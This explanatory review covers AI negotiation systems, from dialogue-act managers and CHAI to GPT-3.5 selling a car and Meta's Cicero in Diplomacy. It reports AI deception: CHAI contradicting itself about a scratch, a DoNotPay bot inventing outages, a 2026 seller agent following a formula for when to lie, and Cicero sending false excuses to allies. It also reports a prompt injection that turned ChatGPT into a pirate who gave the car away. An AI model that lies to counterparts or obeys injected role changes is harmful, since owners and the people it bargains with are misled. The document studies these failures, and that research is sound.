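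In Deal or No Deal, players score zero if they fail to agree, and the scores reported by He and colleagues do seem to cover all talks. The act-based model trained for points averaged 3.3 with an agreement rate of 38 percent, which would mean a plausible 8.7 points per deal. The rule-assisted system averaged 5.2, the same as its human counterparts, and its human-likeness rating of 4.2 was close to the 4.6 that people received. Its simple rules were to keep an estimate of the other player's values, give up the item for which its own value exceeded the other player's by the least, and ask for something the other player did not seem to want.

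The act-based models kept their sentences varied because the reward did not change the wording, which still came from people. In the word-based model trained for utility, the three most frequent sentences made up 81.6 percent of everything it wrote. They made up 100 percent in the word-based models trained for fairness or for long conversations.

Separating the choice of offer from the wording did not prevent bad strategies. Like the 2017 learner, the utility-trained manager practised against a model trained to imitate people and learned to name a price and refuse to move, and people became annoyed and left. In a chat about a fitness tracker listed at $60, an act-based buyer trained to prolong conversations asked for $36 four times, in different words each time, although the seller had refused to go below $50. But because the acts are readable, a developer can see such a fault and write a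 rule against it. The rule-assisted system makes small concessions because of such a rule.

### Prices as numbers, not words

A network that treats prices as ordinary words can easily follow one price with another that contradicts it. *Show, Price and Negotiate* (Parvaneh, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a word-based seller that responded with $720 after the buyer had agreed to $639. The paper's system replaces every price in the text with a placeholder. One network chooses whether to hold, concede, make a final offer, accept, reject or quit. If the decision is to change the price, a second network picks one of six step sizes, and a third writes the sentence around the placeholder.

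In chats between models, the system built by Parvaneh and colleagues made inconsistent final offers 27 percent of the time without the network that chooses its actions, and never with it. Twenty volunteers then each chatted with either the full system or a word-based one. The full system averaged 4.3 for pricing and 3.8 for human-likeness, against 2.6 and 2.2 for the word-based one, though these averages are rough because there were only 20 chats. The researchers trained their system to reach the prices that people usually agree on, so the pricing ratings measure how sensible its prices were, not whether it got a better price than a person would.

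### Letting a language model propose and a value function choose

Retrieved sentences often fail to answer the question. In one chat, a buyer asked how much the utilities for a flat cost per month, and the retrieval system answered "yes they are". *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses GPT-2, a pre-trained language model, to write a Craigslist seller's replies. For each turn, GPT-2 writes five candidate messages with blanks for the price, and the system draws five candidate prices. A separate network, the value function Q, scores all 25 combinations, and the system picks one at random, strongly favoring high scores.

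Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows if the seller sends reply a in situation s. Verma and colleagues trained it entirely on the recorded human dialogues, without a simulated buyer, by moving each estimate toward this target:

```
target for Q(s, a) = reward + γ × average over next situations s' of
                     [ highest Q(s', a') among a few replies a' that GPT-2 suggests ]
```

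Limiting the choice to GPT-2's suggestions matters because Q was trained only on replies that people wrote. A search over every possible string would find nonsense that Q happens to score highly. Learning from recorded negotiations also avoids the problem of earlier models, which learned to be stubborn by training against an imitator, but the recordings cannot show how a buyer would react to something no human seller tried.

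The reward for a sale was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the listing price, and the reward for a rejected deal was −20. In 50 talks with an automated buyer, CHAI sold the item 66 percent of the time and earned an average of 51 percent of the listing price, counting failures as zero. Against the same buyer, removing the penalty for rejection lowered those figures to 34 and 29 percent, and increasing it raised them to 90 and 68 percent.

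Sixteen people then negotiated twice with each of three models acting as sellers. They rated CHAI's coherence at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 2.66 for the same GPT-2 model without the value function and 2.47 for He and colleagues' act-based model trained for utility. The ratings for human-likeness, in the same order, were 3.47, 2.50 and 2.13. The published results from these 96 chats include only ratings, so they don't show whether CHAI got better prices from people.

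CHAI's sample chats give some reason for doubt. When selling a router advertised at a firm $65, it opened at $52 and finished at $35. It told the buyer that the router had a small scratch, and a few messages later that it wasn't scratched. It offered a pair of old phone batteries for $6, then asked for $7, and finally sold them for $4. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't rewarded for being truthful. CHAI doesn't need hand-written acts, but this also means that a developer has no act to inspect to find out why it raised its price.

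### Aiming for an equal split

*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, by Shea and Yu (2024), returns to explicit acts and adds a search over possible offers. Their system sells a used car and must not accept less than $12,500. The buyer must not pay more than $13,500, and neither knows the other's limit. GPT-4 parses each message into one of four acts: accept, reject, counteroffer or no counteroffer. At each step of the search, GPT-3.5 suggests five possible prices, and a network trained by self-play estimates where each would lead. GPT-3.5 then writes the message offering the chosen price.

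The search aims for what economists call the egalitarian bargaining solution, the deal that makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible:

```
maximise over deals:  min( seller's gain, buyer's gain )
```

For a single price, an equal split is the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits, $13,000. The reward is the smaller of the two sides' gains if the system gets at least its equal share, and the negative of that amount otherwise, so the system prefers to err in its own favor. It has to estimate the buyer's limit from the offers so far.

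Thirty people bargained with this search-based system and with GPT-4, which had only a prompt. The search-based seller sold at an average of $13,032, which gave it 53 percent of the surplus, and GPT-4 sold at an average of $12,702, which gave it 20 percent. The average difference between the two sides' gains was 0.30 of the surplus for the search-based system and 0.61 for GPT-4. People rated the two systems almost equally as negotiators (4.10 and 3.97 out of 5) and for human-likeness (3.93 and 3.97).

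These figures exclude some conversations. Shea and Yu removed those in which their system misread a price or failed to state the one it had chosen, which included every case where it sold below its limit. To treat the two sellers alike, they also removed the cases where GPT-4 sold below its limit. They also left out people who walked away from a profitable deal, which happened only with GPT-4. They do not report the number of removals.

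The result is therefore good evidence that the search picks better prices than a prompted GPT-4 when the rest of the system works. It is weak evidence of how the whole system would do for an owner, because adding a parser and a wording model to the search leads to misread prices, and the owner would bear the consequences. The comparison also has no usable agreement rate. The walkouts might have counted in the new system's favor, but nobody can weigh them against the parser's failures without knowing how many conversations were discarded.

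Both sellers had looked better when GPT-4 played the buyer. In 100 such talks, the search-based system's average difference in gains was 0.12, less than half of what it was with people. GPT-4 as seller got $12,968, which was $266 more than it got from people. A buyer who knew how the search-based seller ends a negotiation could also exploit it by waiting, because on its final turn it accepts anything above $12,600 or offers the car at that price.

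### Offer calculators for current models

Later language models write well enough that the generator needs little design, and recent work concentrates on choosing the offer. Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, has a planner for this, and the planning aid in PieArena has a general-purpose model prepare its move before it writes.

*FishBargain* (Kong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built at Alibaba for people selling second-hand goods on the Chinese platform Xianyu. One module extracts the buyer's price, including indirect forms such as "a 20% discount". A language model then chooses one of seven acts, and if that act needs a price, the system draws one at random between a lower and an upper bound. Because the model tended to use the same phrases whenever it repeated an act, the system also picks a "language skill" at random for each message, such as an emotional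 appeal, a comparison with the market or a warning that the item may soon sell out.

Thousands of sellers have tried FishBargain, but the published results rely on GPT-4o to judge whether a deal occurred and at what price. By that measure, the success rate was 55.3 percent for a plain language model, 68.2 percent with only the price extractor added, and 69.3 percent for the full system. Three annotators who compared 100 sampled dialogues preferred the full system to the one with just the extractor by only 50 to 44 percent. Reading the buyer's price correctly seems to have mattered much more than the acts and skills, at least to these judges, none of whom was a buyer with money to spend.

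For negotiations over several issues, *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a linear-programming solver, a standard tool for finding the best value of a weighted sum within fixed limits. The system estimates what the counterpart wants, has the solver compute counteroffers, and chooses among them based on strategy and how likely the counterpart is to accept.

In the campsite game, for example, suppose the system values food at 5, water at 4 and firewood at 3, believes the counterpart's priorities are the reverse, and wants to leave the counterpart at least 18 points. The best whole-number answer is for the system to keep all the food and two packages of water. This gives the system 23 points and the counterpart 19, for the maximum total of 42. If the estimate of the counterpart's priorities is wrong, the solver will still produce an equally precise answer, but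 it will be based on the wrong values.

Kwon and colleagues report, based on simulations and human evaluations, that ASTRA adapts to shifts in an opponent's stance and achieves favorable outcomes. They also present it as a coach that can recommend an offer to a human negotiator and explain the strategy behind it. The negotiator could then reject a bad recommendation before the other side saw it.

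*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) makes the estimate inspectable. Its agent for the campsite game keeps a probability for each of the six ways the other camper could rank food, water and firewood. A language module scores how well the dialogue fits each ranking, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities. Suppose the other camper mentions cold nights, and someone who ranks firewood first is three times as likely to say this. Two of the six rankings put firewood first, so their combined probability rises from 33 to 60 percent. The agent then scores the possible divisions using its own values and this estimate. If it makes a poor offer, a developer can check whether the error was in the estimate or in the choice of offer.

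Some agents go further and leave the language model almost nothing to decide. In *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026), solvers set the offers in a collection of economic games, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash writes accompanying messages of about 300 characters. The agent classifies an opponent as a holdout after 14 offers without a concession. That may suit games that can run past 90 rounds, but CraigslistBargain's human chats average 9.2 turns, and a person would probably leave long before the fourteenth offer.

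*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) also uses explicit formulas, and its bargaining agent never demands more than 80 percent of the pot. Such formulas make a strategy easier to audit, but not necessarily more honest. In a persuasion game, the paper's seller follows a formula for when to lie. It recommends products honestly at first to build trust, lies only while the buyer still has reason to believe it, and cheats near the end, when too few rounds remain for the buyer to punish it.

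In *Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation (Student Abstract)*, Kitashima, Higa and Fujita give the language model more control by letting it choose among explicit strategies as the negotiation develops. Other systems use one model for everything and separate only its output. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained writes a private thought, a message to the seller and a formal action, and a program can check the action against the budget.

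Separate fields for the message and the action do not guarantee a sound sequence of offers. In a sample dialogue in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), a buyer offers $350 for a bicycle, the seller comes down to $375, and the buyer then lowers its offer to $340. Both fields give $340, so checking that they match would not catch the mistake. A calculator that stores the buyer's last offer could prevent it by comparing the new offer with the old one.

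### What the acts cannot carry

One of Shea and Yu's published conversations shows that reducing a message to a dialogue act can lose important information, even with GPT-4 as the parser. The system, as the seller, asks $13,500. The buyer claims a BATNA, saying that another option costs $12,750, and suggests a middle ground. The system treats the $12,750 as an offer, says it is too low, and asks for $13,250. If the claim were true and the cars equally good, no buyer should pay that. The two settled on $13,000, so the mistake did no visible harm, but none of the system's four acts could have represented the buyer's claim to have an alternative.

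Side offers cause a different problem once a fluent model writes the messages. The retrieval system built by He and colleagues could mention delivery only if an old message contained it. FishBargain's list of language skills includes "added value", such as gifts or free shipping, and the system selects skills at random, regardless of the price. The model may therefore offer free shipping on an item already at its lowest price, and the price module would not count the loss. Parvaneh and colleagues left the cost and availability of such extras to future work.

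Where the extra terms are known, as in the campsite game or a standard employment contract, designers can solve this by listing them in advance and giving each a value. The calculator can then trade delivery against dollars as readily as food against firewood. On an open market, a buyer may propose something nobody listed, such as paying half now or taking the old lamp as well. A system with a fixed set of acts has to ignore the proposal or force it into the wrong category, while a language model that chooses its own offers can at least consider it. A reasonable compromise is to let the model interpret such proposals and suggest replies, while a separate program enforces the reservation value and refuses any term without an assigned value.

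## What BlenderBot, GPT-3 and later chat models bring to bargaining

Language models learn from a wide range of text, so they can respond to proposals that no designer listed in advance. Facebook (now Meta) and OpenAI released such models between 2020 and 2022, but neither company trained them to get good deals. Facebook wanted people to enjoy talking to BlenderBot, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue a given text.

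### A chatbot judged as company

The first BlenderBot had up to 9.4 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. According to Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020), it learned from 1.5 billion examples of public online conversation. The developers then fine-tuned it on Blended Skill Talk, a collection of dialogues that mix empathy, knowledge and personality.

To test BlenderBot, its developers showed people finished chats and asked which speaker they would rather talk to at length and which sounded more human. Three quarters preferred BlenderBot to Google's Meena for a long conversation. Evaluators chose its chats over chats between people 49 percent of the time, but only 21 percent when the developers removed the minimum length for its replies. In a sale, "No, $245" can be the best answer, but evaluators in this kind of test would probably mark it down as dull.

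In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, BlenderBot's makers (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) aim for an agent that people prefer, on average, to a human conversation partner. They say they do not focus on goal-oriented techniques. They explain that open conversation is hard to train by reward because it has no result to score, as a booking or a sale does, and its length may measure habit more than quality. They describe next-word prediction as "far from planning an entire dialogue flow", and note that a model trained this way might never ask the user a question. A negotiator that never asked questions would have trouble finding out what the other side wants.

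*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the last version, which had up to 175 billion parameters and could search the internet. The chatbot also kept short notes in long-term memory, such as that the user has a black cat. In the sale of a used bicycle, it could have looked up the going price and remembered the buyer's budget. But none of its nine modules sets a target or works out what an offer is worth. The smallest model started from R2C2, the pre-trained model that Meta also used for Cicero's dialogue.

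Facebook AI acknowledged that BlenderBot sometimes contradicted itself and invented facts, and expected longer conversations to reveal more of these errors. They matter little in small talk, but in bargaining, a seller who forgets the last price offered can lose money.

### GPT-3 and a goal written in the prompt

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, learned by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Unlike the training of the 2017 network of Lewis and colleagues, its training did not give it a player's goal. A user has to write the goal into the prompt, for example by describing a seller who wants the highest possible price, and GPT-3 then continues the text plausibly. The prompt makes firm-sounding replies more likely, but the training included no check on whether firm-sounding sellers got more money.

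Broad training supplies much of what the earlier systems lacked. Web text includes advertisements, product reviews, complaint letters and advice on haggling, so a model trained on it can write fluently, propose a believable price and give reasons for it. This training does not ensure that the model will stick to that price.

The division of labor is easy to see in the work of Ahmad, Saurabh and colleagues (2023), in *INA*. They needed sample dialogues about bundles of electronic goods, in which a buyer can ask for a lower price or drop an accessory. A program decided what each message should do and at what price, and GPT-J, an openly available model similar in design to GPT-3, put it into words after seeing about four examples. Human experts then corrected the results. The seller's prices came from a formula:

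```
new price = buyer's offer + (old price − buyer's offer) × e^(−k × turn)
```

A larger k produces faster concessions. In a sample dialogue, the buyer drops a stylus from a tablet bundle, which lowers the price to $91,100 (the currency is presumably rupees, not dollars), and then offers $74,700. The seller comes down to $83,300, closing a little under half of the gap.

Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on the finished dialogues, then trained it further with rewards, including one for the gap in price, so that it would pursue its own price goal. They evidently did not expect imitation alone to achieve that. This two-part arrangement is now dated, since the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained in 2026 both picks its prices and writes its messages itself.

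No known controlled experiment has tested BlenderBot or the original GPT-3 in bargaining with people. The 2024 survey by Zhan and colleagues names only systems from 2015 to 2018 in its passage on human evaluation. The closest evidence is a company's demonstration with GPT-3 and several studies of its successors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Ten dollars off an internet bill

In December 2022, Joshua Browder, the head of the consumer-help company DoNotPay, posted a video of a bot bargaining over an engineer's Comcast internet bill. The engineer asked the bot, which used OpenAI's GPT-3 service, to lower the bill without changing the plan, and it opened a text chat with Comcast. Vice's *ChatGPT Can Negotiate Comcast Bills Down For You* and Gizmodo's *This Oddly Polite Chatbot Will Fight With Comcast Support* give largely matching accounts.

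Comcast's automated assistant answered first and then passed the chat to a human agent. The customer's bot sent a long complaint about outages and lost work, mentioned earlier lawsuits against Comcast and threatened legal action. After checking some account details, the agent offered the same service for $10 a month less. The bot also wrote "[insert email address]" instead of an actual address, and it kept returning the agent's thanks long after a person would have stopped.

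Browder told Vice that the bot had made up the outages without anyone mentioning any to it, and he called this a liability problem. He also thought that software had produced at least half of Comcast's side of the conversation, so the chat is only partly a case of a model bargaining with a person. It is also a single case that the product's seller chose to publish. Neither account reports how many attempts failed, or whether Comcast would have given the same discount to any customer who threatened to leave.

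In January 2023, DoNotPay's Joshua Browder dropped a plan to have GPT-3 feed answers to a defendant in court, citing threats from state bar prosecutors, and said the company would stick to consumer rights (Fortune, 2023). ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder* recounts several lawsuits, which Browder dismissed as frivolous, and the removal of the slogan "The World's First Robot Lawyer" from the company's website. It also reports that two people compared Browder's success figures for parking tickets with public records and found that the figures did not match.

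The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then challenged DoNotPay's advertising. Its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.* (2025), alleges that the company never tested whether its legal features worked as a human lawyer would. The FTC says the final order requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

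None of the FTC's counts is about bill negotiation, so the case is not evidence for or against the Comcast result. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and newer bargaining products such as Alibaba's FishBargain use a separate module to set the price.

### Forty-one negotiations over a used car

For *Negotiating with LLMs* (2023), Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse set up a stand at a public event in central Europe and invited visitors to buy a used car from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They told visitors that the seller was ChatGPT, that the car was worth between $10,000 and $50,000, and that the aim was to pay as little as possible. The seller always opened at $45,000. The 41 negotiations averaged 8.4 minutes, and in about a quarter of them two people played together. Passers-by could watch the screen, which may have encouraged some players to show off.

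ChatGPT received the same range of values, with instructions to maximise the price and negotiate hard but also to agree on a fair price. It had no reservation value, so its share of a surplus and how often it broke a limit cannot be calculated from the results. There was also no human seller for comparison.

About 60 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal. The average price was $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. A quarter of the participants failed to get below $30,000, the middle of the range, while about a tenth got below $10,000. The statistical analysis includes a price for all 41 negotiations, so the average seems to include last offers that nobody accepted.

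ChatGPT usually made small concessions and proposed to meet in the middle, whatever the buyer did. One buyer typed nothing but numbers:

| Buyer's bid | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| $9,000 | $40,000 |
| $20,000 | $35,000 |
| $15,000 | $30,000 |

The buyer's third bid was $5,000 lower than the second, but ChatGPT still cut its asking price by another $5,000 and called the bid a step in the right direction. In a different chat, it asked for $42,000 and, when the buyer refused, raised its price to $43,500.

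Inventing defects was more effective. After one buyer complained of rust spots, ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, cut the price to $10,000 and called this its final offer. Complaints about winter tyres and torn upholstery led to two more final offers, at $9,500 and $9,000. The car existed only in the conversation, so ChatGPT had no record to check the complaints against, but it did not have to accept them all.

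The most extreme dialogue came from someone who tried the game before the event. The buyer persuaded ChatGPT that prices were as low as they might be for a wreck in Vietnam. Pasting in the same remark about a missing airbag lowered the price from $3,000 to $2,000, and the two eventually settled on the equivalent of $20.83. The buyer then asked for $400 off for selling the tyres. ChatGPT subtracted correctly and concluded that it owed the buyer $379.17.

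Another buyer got the car for free with a prompt injection, a message designed to replace the model's instructions. The buyer told ChatGPT to become a kind-hearted pirate who could prevent a nuclear explosion by giving the car away. A blunter instruction to forget the prompt ended the game.

Schneider and colleagues list falsely accusing the model of an error as a trick, but the buyer in their example was right. The buyer wanted to pay between $15,000 and $20,000, and ChatGPT offered $20,000 as the middle of that range. When the buyer objected, ChatGPT apologised and went down to $17,500, which is the middle. ChatGPT's real mistake was to let the buyer's wishes define the range.

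ChatGPT could also concede too little. It held out for $40,000 when a buyer offered about half of that, and people commonly left after two such refusals. It refused $20,000 from one person but offered the car to another for $9,000, which a sensible seller with a fixed limit would not do.

Schneider and colleagues report that buyers who wrote shorter messages got better prices, but their regression suggests the opposite. Its coefficient for message length is negative, so longer messages went with lower prices. With only 41 negotiations, either reading is a weak basis for advice.

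Newer models no longer show GPT-3.5's failures, at least in ordinary bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models against other models and counted 54 percent of negotiations as irrational for the older GPT-4o-mini and none for GPT-5.2. Zhu and colleagues have since tested GPT-5 against business students. Neither study reproduced the situation of a crowd of visitors trying to trick the seller.

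### Following instructions and pleasing the user

Unlike the original GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were instruction-tuned. In the usual method, people write example answers to requests and rank several of the model's own answers. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly.

Instruction tuning makes a goal in the prompt more effective because the model learns to treat it as an instruction, not just as text to continue. GPT-3.5 still did not always follow instructions. In early trials of the car game, ChatGPT often wrote the buyer's messages as well as its own, although it had been told to take turns. Schneider and colleagues solved this by giving it the exact words of its first message.

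The rankings also favour answers that satisfy the person making the request. An assistant is supposed to help that person, but in a negotiation the person typing is the counterpart. The car game made this confusion worse because its instructions were in the buyer's voice and included the words "I want to buy". From the text alone, the person who told ChatGPT to negotiate hard appeared to be the same person who later asked for a discount.

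Schneider and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which can make a model agree even with incorrect claims, caused some of the failures they saw. Their experiment could not test this because they did not compare the same model with and without the tuning. Instruction tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2017 imitation model also conceded too easily and nobody had trained it to be helpful.

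GPT-4 also conceded readily in the car sale that Shea and Yu staged with people, although its prompt set a firm minimum of $12,500. In one published chat, it asked for $13,000, and when the buyer offered $12,000, it immediately came down to $12,800. The buyer then said they could pay at most $12,500, and GPT-4 agreed that the car was worth that much and sold it. Because the price was GPT-4's minimum, the buyer, who could have paid $13,500, got the entire surplus.

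Shea and Yu shortened the prompt because the full case description led models to share too much information, and they told GPT-4 to keep its limit secret. In their tests between models, GPT-3.5 was the worst seller of the eight systems. It averaged $12,644 against a GPT-4 buyer, or about 14 percent of the surplus.

Later language models were also agreeable negotiators. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and a mathematical bargaining program in the same trading game. The language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, whereas people made strategic concessions that reflected ideas of fairness. The groups' total gains could still be similar, so final scores would not always show this difference. More recently, Hua and colleagues reduced the tendency to give way by training a model specifically to negotiate.

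### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 understood

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at understanding the recorded negotiations that Kwon and colleagues used, but it still made many mistakes. The table gives some of their results by type of task, for models given no examples.

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the rules and values before the talks | Accuracy | Over 70% | 81% | 100% (simple parser) |
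| Name the highest and lowest priorities, easier questions | Accuracy | 67.7% | 91.0% | |
| Name the highest and lowest priorities, harder questions | Accuracy | 63.8% | 82.5% | |
| Label what a message does or which tactic it uses | Macro-F1 | 52.5% | 62.4% | |
| Write the next message in the campsite game: coherence | 1 to 5 | 3.60 | 4.05 | 4.14 (people) |
| Write the next message in the campsite game: strategy | 1 to 5 | 3.01 | 3.24 | 3.38 (people) |

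Macro-F1 gives every label the same weight, however rare it is. On the labelling tasks, GPT-4's plain accuracy was 89.8 percent, much higher than its macro-F1, because it did well on common labels and missed many of the rare ones. Flan-T5, a much smaller model, beat GPT-4 on most of these tasks after training on labelled examples. A small specialised model could therefore have been the better choice at the time for the parser in a modular system.

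GPT-4's predictions of how much one player liked the other correlated at 0.39 with the players' own ratings. It often predicted a neutral or mildly friendly attitude when the player reported liking the other strongly. A negotiator that underestimates goodwill might make concessions to protect a relationship that is not at risk.

As Kwon and colleagues showed the models more of a conversation, the models tended to get better at working out the partner's priorities but worse at answering questions about their own, which were stated at the start of the prompt. This may be part of why long negotiations go wrong, since the owner's instructions end up thousands of words further back than the counterpart's latest argument.

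The models did not always use a remark they had understood. In one campsite dialogue, a player volunteered to give up all the firewood because they had a fire starter and were good at lighting fires, but the models' counteroffers did not reflect this. The models also tended to agree to unfair offers, and Kwon and colleagues found this hard to correct by changing the prompt.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy to close to 100 percent on the arithmetic tasks where this was tried. Current reasoning models work step by step by default.

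Kwon and colleagues trace the weak strategy to next-word training, which teaches a model to write plausible replies but not ones that serve its goal. They recommend adding reinforcement learning on the negotiation task. Several groups have since done this with large models, including Liu and colleagues. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) also describes training a 30-billion-parameter model in the same way to bargain where several buyers compete.

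## Cicero: a dialogue model directed by a planner in Diplomacy

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to work out a strategy as they wrote. Cicero, which Meta introduced in November 2022, also uses a language model to write its messages, but a separate planner decides what to ask for. It plays Diplomacy, a 1959 board game in which seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins.

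Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can add its strength to another unit's attack or defence, even if a different player owns that unit, so much of the talk is about who will support whom. Agreements are not binding, so they are worth something only if the other player then gives the promised order.

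### A truce at sea

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Cicero, gives an example in which Cicero plays France and has been fighting England. Cicero proposes a truce so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. What Cicero does next depends on England's reply.

Cicero begins by predicting everyone's orders. A network trained on human games reads the board and the conversation and gives each possible set of orders a probability. Imitation alone is unreliable here, because the network may learn accidental links between what people write and what they do. An algorithm called piKL therefore corrects the predictions, on the assumption that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people do:

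```
U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ × KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)
```

Here π_i is player i's policy, meaning the probabilities of that player's possible orders, and π_−i is everyone else's. The value u_i is how well player i can expect to do. The policy τ_i is the imitation network's prediction, and KL measures how far π_i departs from it. A large λ keeps the prediction close to human habit, and a small λ moves it toward whatever pays best. The algorithm approaches a solution in rounds, and in each round it computes

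```
probability of action a ∝ τ_i(a) × exp( Q_i(a) / λ )
```

where Q_i(a) is the value of action a given the current predictions for the other players. It then averages the results over the rounds.

Suppose that England has agreed to the truce, that people in this position keep such a promise 80 percent of the time, and that breaking it would be worth 0.1 more to England. In a single round, the predicted chance that England attacks is 22 percent with λ at 1, 40 percent with λ at 0.1 and 97 percent with λ at 0.02. Cicero accounts for a promise through τ_i and for the incentive to break it through the value, without a separate lie detector for its opponents' messages.

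If England agrees to leave the English Channel, Cicero, playing France, puts the chance of a retreat at 85 percent, withdraws its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90 percent, keeps its armies where they are and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees on condition that France also give up its positions in Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but refuses to move the armies because that would leave it too exposed. GPT-3.5 often had no such check on a counterpart's proposal when selling a used car.

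Conversations are private, so Cicero has to allow for deals it cannot see. It first predicts each player separately, based on its own conversation with that player. It then samples 1,000 combinations of orders and gives more weight to those that fit together as coordinated play would. Finally, it chooses its own orders:

```
chosen action = the a that maximises  u_i(a, predicted play of the others) + λ × log τ_i(a)
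with λ = 0.003
```

The second term slightly favors orders that fit Cicero's messages. If u_i measures a share of the final score, Cicero will still choose orders that are ten times less likely given the conversation if they gain it more than 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percent of the total.

The values come from self-play, which had made the 2017 negotiators of Lewis and colleagues stubborn. Meta's team had met a similar problem in Diplomacy without dialogue. Their algorithm was superhuman in the two-player game but did badly in games with several people, because it had never learned how people form alliances. For Cicero, the team applied piKL's penalty during self-play so that the simulated players stayed close to human play. They relied on recorded human moves, which already reflect whatever the players had agreed, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation.

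### From plan to message

The planner passes the dialogue model an intent, which is a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's orders are the ones it currently plans to give. For the recipient, the planner considers only orders that the recipient is likely to give or would benefit from, and picks the ones that are best for Cicero. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the dialogue model might ask for that support in return for an earlier favor. The planner handles strategy and the dialogue model handles wording, like the manager and generator of He and colleagues, but Cicero's dialogue model composes its sentences instead of retrieving them.

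To teach the model this link, Bakhtin and colleagues needed an intent for each of the nearly 13 million messages in their 40,408 recorded games with dialogue. They trained another network, on conversations that seemed truthful, to predict what the two players would do if the talk stopped at a given message, and used its predictions as labels. The orders players eventually gave would have been poor labels, since some players lied and others changed their minds later. The network's labels matched the content of the messages 97 percent of the time on a small test set, compared with 77 percent for a simpler method.

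The dialogue model started from R2C2, a network with 2.7 billion parameters trained on internet text. Shuster and colleagues built the smallest BlenderBot 3 on the same network, but neither it nor Cicero was built from the other. R2C2 came from an earlier Meta system that searched the internet before replying. According to *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022), R2C2's pre-training combined ordinary language modelling with dialogue, unlike that of BlenderBot 1 and 2.

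Diplomacy experts judged messages for 126 game situations, before any filtering. The results suggest how much the board and the plan add to a model that has seen only conversation:

| Dialogue model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With the board and an intent (Cicero) | 87% | 93% | 37% |

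About one message in eight still contradicted the board, so Cicero writes several candidate messages and filters them. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and they caught 83 percent of it in a test. Another filter removes messages that make the intended orders seem less likely. In a test, it caught 65 percent of the messages that didn't match the intended orders and removed 24 percent of all messages.

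The last important filter estimates how a message would change the other players' orders, and blocks it if the change would hurt Cicero. Cicero needs this filter because the intent contains its actual plan, and an honest message to the victim of an attack would reveal the attack. The filter worked only moderately well. Experts preferred the messages it accepted to those it rejected 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

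The filter also had a side effect, which Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behavior. When Cicero planned something an ally would dislike, every candidate message was honest about the plan, so the filter blocked them all and Cicero sent nothing. The next turn, it would often apologize for not seeing the ally's message in time, probably because people in the training data write this after a silence. The excuse was untrue, but players often accepted it and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero did not repeatedly use it on the same person.

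### Forty games on webDiplomacy

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. The league allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, and Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Its average score was 25.8 percent, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent.

Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, and its six opponents averaged 12.4 percent. The seven scores in a game seem to add up to 100 percent (25.8 + 6 × 12.4 = 100.2), so an equal share would be 14.3 percent, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that. The more often quoted comparison, that Cicero more than doubled its opponents' average score, is also correct, but that ratio is higher because every point Cicero won lowered the opponents' average.

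Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. These are strong results against regular players, but they do not show that Cicero was better than every human, since one person finished above it in the league.

The players did not know that one of them was an AI. The website tells its users that it has taken part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players, but nobody announced an AI player in these games, and Meta revealed Cicero's participation only after the research ended. No message during play suggested that anyone had noticed, though one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short turns helped Cicero go undetected, because people in a hurry also make mistakes.

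### Winning by talk or by moves

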